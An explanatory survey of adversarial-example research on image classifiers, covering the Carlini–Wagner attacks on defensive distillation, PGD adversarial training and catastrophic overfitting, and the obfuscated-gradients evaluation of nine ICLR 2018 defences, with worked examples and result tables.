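The saliency map attack also fails on distilled networks when it uses the logits, and this is harder to explain. The attack as first published used the logits because its designers had found that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, but they told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to the probabilities when testing distillation. Carlini and Wagner point out that the logit version treats all changes in the logits as equally important, and may reject a useful pixel because it also raises the logit of a class that has almost no chance of being predicted. They argue that larger logits make this worse, but scale alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by the same factor doesn't change the signs of α and β or the ranking of the pairs. The distilled network's logits must also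 differ in their relative sizes.

DeepFool's steps don't depend on the scale of the logits either, because the scale factor cancels in the update formula. Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool fails on distilled networks because the gradients of the probabilities vanish, which would not affect a version that used the logits. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still fails when the attacker divides the logits by T.

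### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

In August 2016, a month after their short paper, the two researchers published a set of attacks that needed no special adjustment for distillation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the same problem as the L-BFGS method, finding the closest image that receives a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack tries to

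minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ, with x + δ in [0, 1]ᵈ

Here c multiplies the loss, whereas in the L-BFGS formula it multiplied the size of the perturbation. The loss f is

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is how far the target class's logit is below the largest logit among the other classes. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the second class as the target, it is 5 − 3 = 2. When the difference is negative, the network outputs the target label t.

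The constant κ is a confidence margin. At κ = 0, the loss stops falling when the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes, and from then on the attack only reduces the size of the perturbation. At κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 higher than any other, which gives a larger perturbation and a misclassification with higher confidence.

This loss doesn't use the softmax, so it can't saturate. If distillation makes every logit 100 times as large, f at κ = 0 also becomes 100 times as large, and dividing c by 100 restores the original problem.

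The attack handles the pixel limits by changing the variable. Instead of searching over δ, it searches over an unrestricted w and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared tanh with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat regions, where a pixel that has gone far past its limit has no gradient to bring it back. Tanh was convenient but not clearly better than clipping after each step. For their best loss, the average distances on MNIST were 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

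The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation short and making the attack succeed. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer than necessary. The attack therefore uses a binary search for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. For each c it minimises the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. The perturbation found with the smallest successful c was within 5% of the length found with the best c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

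Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack can start from several random points near the image. It also rounds its result to whole brightness steps and, if necessary, adjusts one value at a time to recover any quality lost in rounding.

### Comparing the losses

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after testing seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases. The table gives results for five of these losses, all with random target classes and the tanh variable.

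| Loss | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between the target's probability and 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Difference in probability | 44% | 3.22 |
| Difference in logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Difference in logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The two losses with low success rates have small mean distances partly because the averages leave out the images on which the attack failed. When the attack aimed at the most difficult of the nine wrong classes, it succeeded in only 18% of cases using the difference in probability, but in all cases using the difference in logits. Both losses measure the gap between the same two classes and reach zero at the same point. They differ only in whether they measure the gap before or after the softmax.

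Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was the worst of the losses that always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% longer than those of the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner describe it as the worst performer, but that is true only within this group, since the losses based directly on probabilities often failed.

They explain the difference by looking at the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one of the weaker losses, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times as large. A c large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary, where the loss dominates and distance has almost no effect on the search. For the loss in the second row of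 the table, the average c needed was 10⁶. When the loss uses logits, the two terms of the objective stay roughly in proportion, so one value of c works for the whole search.

This comparison used an ordinary network, so the choice of loss matters even without a defence that enlarges the logits.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed to lowering the loss. It then restores the original value of the pixel that contributed least and excludes that pixel from later runs. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The saliency map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more.

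The ℓ∞ norm has a different problem, because it penalises only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the penalty reduces the first change but doesn't stop the second from growing, so the search can swing back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.45, this penalises both changes. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all changes are below it, until the attack fails.

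For both versions, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. Each run begins from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation.

### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the 2015 networks and distilled them at T = 100. All the earlier attacks failed on the distilled networks, but the three new ones reached the chosen target on every image. These are the mean distances over the first 1,000 test images, with random targets:

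| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, where distances rose by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by about 80%. Training on soft labels may have made that network somewhat more robust, or the attack may have ended further from the true minimum. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the measured distances are only upper bounds on the minimum. Even so, the average ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is below the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

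Carlini and Wagner trained networks on MNIST at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the mean ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples their attack produced. But the saliency map attack's success rate fell rapidly over the same range, as it had in 2015.

The results on ordinary networks also show that the existing attacks were not close to optimal. On MNIST, the saliency map attack changed 45 to 56 pixels on average, depending on whether it used probabilities or logits, while the new ℓ0 attack changed 16. With the easiest target class for each image, the new ℓ2 attack had a mean distance of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool.

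### Breaking the defence without its gradients

Since adversarial examples often transfer between networks, an attacker may not need the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST by raising the confidence margin κ. They first trained two ordinary networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. They recommend this test for any defence, even one that blocks gradients completely.

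Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's creators, accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that optimisation attacks could evade the defence because it had destroyed the gradients that other attacks relied on without reducing the model's errors. They called this gradient masking, a problem later found in many other defences. They also noted that the attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) could evade distillation by training an undefended substitute network and transferring adversarial examples from it.

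Papernot and McDaniel proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. The more uncertain the first network is about a training image, the more weight the image's new label gives to the extra class. In tests that they called preliminary and ran only on MNIST, transferred attacks succeeded about as often as direct ones, which suggests that the new version relied less on masked gradients. But its accuracy on clean images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence, and an optimisation attack still got past it at some settings.

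### Computation and tuning

The stronger attacks needed far more computation. In the comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 steps for each image and target. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, making about 400,000 queries, over 10,000 times as many as DeepFool's original code used on an undefended network. Most of the steps were unnecessary, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000. Carlini and Wagner reported that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

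The user also has to choose the range of c, the number of steps and the number of starting points. A bad choice can make a network look more robust than it is. On MNIST, the useful values of c lay roughly between 0.1 and 1. If distillation makes the logits 100 times as large, the useful values fall to between 0.001 and 0.01. A search that never goes below 0.1 would still break the distilled network, but would overestimate the distance to its decision boundary.

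Other attacks can use the logit difference without the rest of the method. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the Carlini–Wagner loss and a version of the saliency map as separate components that can be combined with others to build new attacks. The logit difference still scales with the logits, but a loss introduced later with AutoAttack removes this dependence.

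## Adversarial training and the projected gradient descent attack

Adversarial training is a defence that uses an attack to perturb the training images and teaches the network to label the perturbed images correctly. The L-BFGS attack was too slow to run at every training step. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 needs only one gradient per image, which made adversarial training practical, but networks trained with it often failed against any stronger attack. In 2017 a group at MIT trained networks against an iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and both the attack and the defence became standard.

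### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss around the image with its linear approximation:

L(x + δ, k) ≈ L(x, k) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, k)

The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attack only has to make g·δ as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. This product is a sum with one term, gᵢδᵢ, for each pixel. Under an ℓ∞ budget every δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. The best choice is +ε where the slope gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

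δ = ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method raises the linearised loss by ε · ‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By Hölder's inequality, this is the largest increase possible when each input value can change by at most ε. The method finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, because the loss depends only on a linear score. For a deep network it gives an approximation, which is less accurate the more the loss curves.

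With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method made a maxout neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained such a network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on perturbed images, computing new perturbations as the weights changed. The error rate on perturbed images fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of ±ε instead, the error rate was 86.2%. The 17.9% was measured with the same attack that had produced the training images, as were DeepFool's training gains.

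### Iteration, projection and a random start

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, repeated the gradient sign step many times, changing each pixel by one brightness level per step and recomputing the gradient each time. After every step they clipped the image so that no pixel was more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from a random point within the budget. The PGD update is

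xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, k)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack performs gradient descent on the negative loss, so it increases the loss.

In an example with two pixels, changing their brightness by a and b levels raises the loss by 3a − b + ab/2, in arbitrary units. The budget lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels in either direction. The gradient at the original image is (3, −1), so the fast gradient sign method changes the pixels by (8, −8). The linear approximation predicts that this will raise the loss by 32, but the term ab/2 is −32, so the loss stays the same.

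At any other point the gradient is (3 + b/2, −1 + a/2). PGD with α = 3, started here from the original image, takes these steps:

| Step | Gradient | Before projection | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | 7.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 18 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (9, 3) | (8, 3) | 33 |
| 4 | (4.5, 3) | (11, 6) | (8, 6) | 42 |
| 5 | (6, 3) | (11, 9) | (8, 8) | 48 |

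The second pixel first gets darker, then gets lighter once the gradient changes sign. The final rise of 48 is the largest possible within the budget. A random start can lead to a smaller rise. From (−5, −7), the first step leads to (−8, −10), which the projection moves to (−8, −8). The gradient there points outside the allowed region, so the attack stays at that point, with a rise of only 16. Testers therefore run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result for each image.

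### Min-max training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

minimise over θ the average over (x, k) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, k) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack returns. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget could cause an error. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a smooth loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLU units are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

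Adversarial training depends on PGD coming close to the inner maximum, but the loss has many local maxima where PGD could stop. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on the same image, and the loss levelled off at similar values after a few iterations. They then used 100,000 random starts for each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

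They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every run used the same loss and the same kind of step. On a distilled network whose gradients are zero, all runs would agree as well, because none of them would move. The tests of the trained networks with other attacks are therefore important:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
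|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps from 20 starts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner logit difference | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The percentages are accuracies under attack. With ordinary training, the MNIST network classified only 6.4% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

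The MNIST result is less impressive than it seems. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This works because a change of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the midpoint, but the same shortcut is not available for colour photographs.

Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn to classify clean images with ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to the more complicated boundary that robustness requires, which has to separate whole cubes around the images instead of single points.

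### Networks that resist only one step

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under a single-step attack and 1.5% under an iterated one. An ordinary network classified 0.7% correctly under the iterated attack, so the training gave almost no protection against it.

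Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen. Training on single-step examples lowers the loss at one point per image, the point where the gradient sends the attack. The network can become robust throughout the budget, or its loss can curve near the image so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. Either outcome satisfies the training objective. To test this explanation, they attacked the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues with a small random step before the single gradient step. The error rate rose from 26.6% without the random step to 64.8% with it. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network also did better than the direct attack, producing error rates of up to 36.3%.

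In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at ε = 8/255 and tested it throughout training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Until then, the average loss that PGD reached had never been more than 5% above the average loss that FGSM reached.

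They also measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. The cosine fell sharply when the PGD accuracy did, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' explanation. The network trained with ten PGD steps kept a robust accuracy of about 50%.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) seemed to solve the problem by starting each single step from a random point, which raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. They thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the allowed region, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. They attribute the random start's benefit to shorter perturbations,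 for which the linear approximation is more accurate. With early stopping, reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 worked about as well as a random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

The random start also stops working at larger budgets, and at ε = 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. It can also fail when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a frequent problem of single-step training and lists more than a dozen proposed remedies.

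### Weaknesses of PGD as a test

PGD is far stronger than a single step, but its results depend on settings the tester has to choose, such as the step size α. In the two-pixel example, the attack reaches the maximum in five steps with α = 3 and in 13 with α = 1. With α = 8, it alternates forever between (8, −8) and (0, 0) without raising the loss.

Standard PGD doesn't check whether the loss is still rising, so it can't respond when progress stalls. Croce and Hein ran a version with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, for 1,000 iterations on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss tended to level off below the value their own attack reached by adjusting its step size automatically, so a large number of iterations doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

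PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish, as it did for distilled networks. Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. They also compared losses on a large set of defended networks, using the best general setting for PGD. The Carlini–Wagner logit difference gave the stronger attack on average, with a robust accuracy of 50.42%, compared with 54.84% under cross-entropy. However, no loss is best for every network. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy gave the stronger attack at equal numbers of steps.

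Using too few restarts also inflates the measured accuracy. On that MNIST network, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one random start and 90.4% with 20. Runs from different starts may end at similar losses, but a small difference is enough to change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. Without early stopping, 20 starts take 800 steps per image instead of 40.

### What the path of an attack reveals

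PGD passes through a series of images on its way to the final one, and some researchers use this path as an additional measure of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether it is a good one. He trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey pictures of clothing, in three ways: on clean images, and on equal mixtures of clean images and 20-step PGD examples at ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2. He measured accuracy with 20-step PGD from three random starts:

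| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained at ε = 0.1 lost nearly all its robustness when the perturbation budget doubled, so robustness at one budget is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one.

For the paths, Durgule used 3,000 correctly classified images per network, with one random start per image. He recorded the loss at every step, the cosine between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first changed. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but the average cosine at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. Durgule concluded that neither loss curves nor gradient alignment reliably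 measures robustness, and that the time to failure separates the networks best.

The evidence supports only part of this. Durgule contrasts the similar loss curves with the 60-point gap in accuracy at ε = 0.2, but the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks differ by only about two points and similar curves would be expected. The result on gradient alignment is more convincing, because the cosines differed widely while robust accuracy at the same budget was almost equal. Failure times can distinguish these two networks only on a minority of images, since the accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survived the three-start attack at ε = 0.1. The study also covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

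### Why the defence lasted, and what it costs

Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that adversarial training was one of the few defences nobody had defeated, and in 2025 You and Lee called it the most common defence. The training method helps to explain why it has held up. Each training example comes from several gradients computed at different points, so a misleading gradient at only one of them has little benefit in training. The finished network also has no random or non-differentiable parts to obstruct a tester's gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that other researchers had formally verified the robustness of small adversarially trained networks, and that nobody had broken the larger ones in public challenges. The protection is only partial, though, since the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still misclassified more than half the test images under attack.

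PGD training lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, so it made more than two and a half times as many errors. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

PGD training also takes much longer than ordinary training. Wong and colleagues estimate that training against N attack steps takes about N times as long. They list 4,966 minutes for the original seven-step training on CIFAR-10 and about 12 for their single-step method, but the networks and training schedules differed. When they applied the same speed-ups to both methods, PGD training took 69 minutes and reached a robust accuracy of 50.69%, compared with 46.06% for their best single-step network. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on adversarial examples made with iterative attacks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*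 (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which used 53 machines with one graphics card each.

Robustness under one norm carries over only partly to others. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε never changes a pixel by more than ε, so robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness up to an ℓ2 length of about 0.031. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 16 times as large. A network may do better than this guarantee. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy for their MNIST network even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which allows changes that might confuse a person. But they measured this with PGD, and a weak attack can greatly overstate the ℓ2 robustness of such networks, as DeepFool did.

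## Nine defences from ICLR 2018 and the problem of obfuscated gradients

By 2017 so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. A year later, a similar test covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven of them made their gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

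### Ten detectors in 2017

One of the detectors adds an eleventh class to the ten digits of MNIST. Its designers train a network, generate adversarial examples against it, and train a second network to put those examples in the extra class. The second network caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack had found on the first. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the second network. The attack made it output the chosen digit every time, and the mean ℓ2 distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

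Another detector runs the network about 30 times on an image, using dropout to switch off a different random selection of units each time, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 75% of adversarial examples from the ordinary attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner needed two attempts to get past the detector. They first attacked a single function that combined the classifier's logits with the measured variance, but the detector still caught 60% of the results. The variance depends on probabilities, so no single constant c suited the whole search, as with the probability-based losses they had tested in 2016. They then left the variance out, sampled several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up their logit losses. An image that gets the same wrong label from every copy also has a low variance. This attack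 succeeded 98% of the time.

The dropout detector made the attack harder, raising the mean distance from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, though the changes to the CIFAR-10 images were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

They also found that results on MNIST could be misleading. One detector relied on a statistical difference between real digits and adversarial examples, but that difference came from the edges of the images. Border pixels are almost always black in MNIST, and attacks made them slightly grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

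### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined every defence accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, after excluding two defences with certificates and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each within the limits its designers had set. The attacker knew the network and the defence, but not the random values that a randomised defence would draw.

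Seven of the nine defences had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They reserve this term for defences whose design makes the gradients useless, rather than networks whose gradients become misleading through training. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten bits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7, so a tiny change to the pixel usually has no effect. Another defence applies one of five transformations to the image, such as JPEG compression or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. The third is a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are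 distributed. The list of nearest neighbours can change abruptly as the image changes, so the gradient for the current list points in a misleading direction.

Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off randomly chosen units in each layer. Another defence resizes the image by a random amount and pads it with black pixels at random positions.

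Very long computations can make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to replace the input with a similar image that the model could have produced. (Later defences do this with diffusion models.) The replacement takes many steps, and the gradient through them is a product of many factors, which can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The gradients of distilled networks had vanished for a different reason, the saturation of the softmax.

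### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, any of which can accompany any kind of obfuscation:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
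- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

None of this should happen if the gradient attack works properly, because more steps, more information or a larger distance limit can only help an attacker. Some of the ICLR papers had reported such results themselves. Adversarial examples made on another network cut the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Against Defense-GAN, an attack with no distance limit succeeded on 30% of images for the weakest version and on fewer than 5% for the strongest, even though such an attack could replace the image with a picture of another digit.

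Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the symptoms do not identify every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still have obfuscated gradients.

### BPDA on a defence that rounds pixels

Suppose a defence passes the image x through a processing step g and then through an ordinary classifier f. If g has no useful derivative, the attacker can still use g in the forward pass, which computes the output, and replace it with a similar function that has a useful derivative in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

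Many of these steps are designed to leave clean images nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest replacement is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and the gradient becomes

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel of a two-pixel image to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The classifier's score for the rounded pixels a and b is f(a, b) = a² + b − 0.55, and its label is correct when the score is positive. The image is (0.54, 0.37), and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the true gradient of the defended classifier is (0, 0) and PGD does not move from its starting point.

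With BPDA, the attacker rounds the image to (0.6, 0.4) and computes the gradient of f there, which is (2a, 1) = (1.2, 1). Both entries are positive, so darkening both pixels should lower the score. With a step size of 0.03, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.54, 0.37) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.21 | 0.11 |
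| 1 | (0.51, 0.34) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.31) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.28) | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.19 | −0.07 |

The first step doesn't change the defended score, but the approximate gradient keeps the attack moving until the pixels cross a rounding threshold. The last column shows why the forward pass has to use the real defence. An attacker who ignored the rounding would stop after the second step, with an image that the defended classifier still labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and far less effective against thermometer encoding.

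BPDA doesn't require g to be close to the identity. For thermometer encoding, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" replaced each abrupt change from 0 to 1 with a gradual one. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more iterations.

### Averaging over randomness and changing the variable

For a randomised defence, the attacker wants an image that gets a wrong label whatever random values the defence draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the average gradient. If t is a random transformation, then

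∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

and the attacker estimates the right-hand side from a number of random draws at each step. Suppose a defence applies one of two transformations with equal probability, and their gradients are (5, 1) and (−3, 1). An attack that uses one draw per step moves the first pixel back and forth. The average is (1, 1), which gives a consistent direction for both pixels.

The designers of random resizing and padding had tried a similar attack with a small fixed set of patterns, and their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When they drew new random patterns at each step, accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

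Attackers can overcome vanishing and exploding gradients by reparameterisation. They write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence leaves every image h(z) unchanged. They then search over z, which keeps the long computation out of the gradient. For Defense-GAN, h can be the generator itself, because a perfect version of the defence would not alter an image the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found such adversarial examples for every image, at a mean ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 on an undefended network.

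But these examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search for the closest generated image is imperfect, so it changed the adversarial examples too. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, so reparameterisation on its own broke none of the nine defences as implemented.

### Claimed and measured accuracy

The table compares the accuracy under attack the designers claimed with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. For defences that can be combined with adversarial training, it gives results for the defence alone.

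| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Data and budget | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | no adaptive attack succeeded | 5% |
| SAP | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | single-step tests only | 0% |
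| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 about 4 | 70% to over 95%, at any distance | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

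The paper counts seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of them completely, including the two listed at 5% and 9% in the table, and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on an earlier network. The claims for both held up, though those for cascade training were modest. At the same budget, PGD training kept more than 70% accuracy.

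The measured accuracies are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, as with any attack. An appendix reports 2% accuracy for the LID detector at a budget of 0.015, while the table reports 5% at twice that budget. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the attack behind the 5% was not the best possible.

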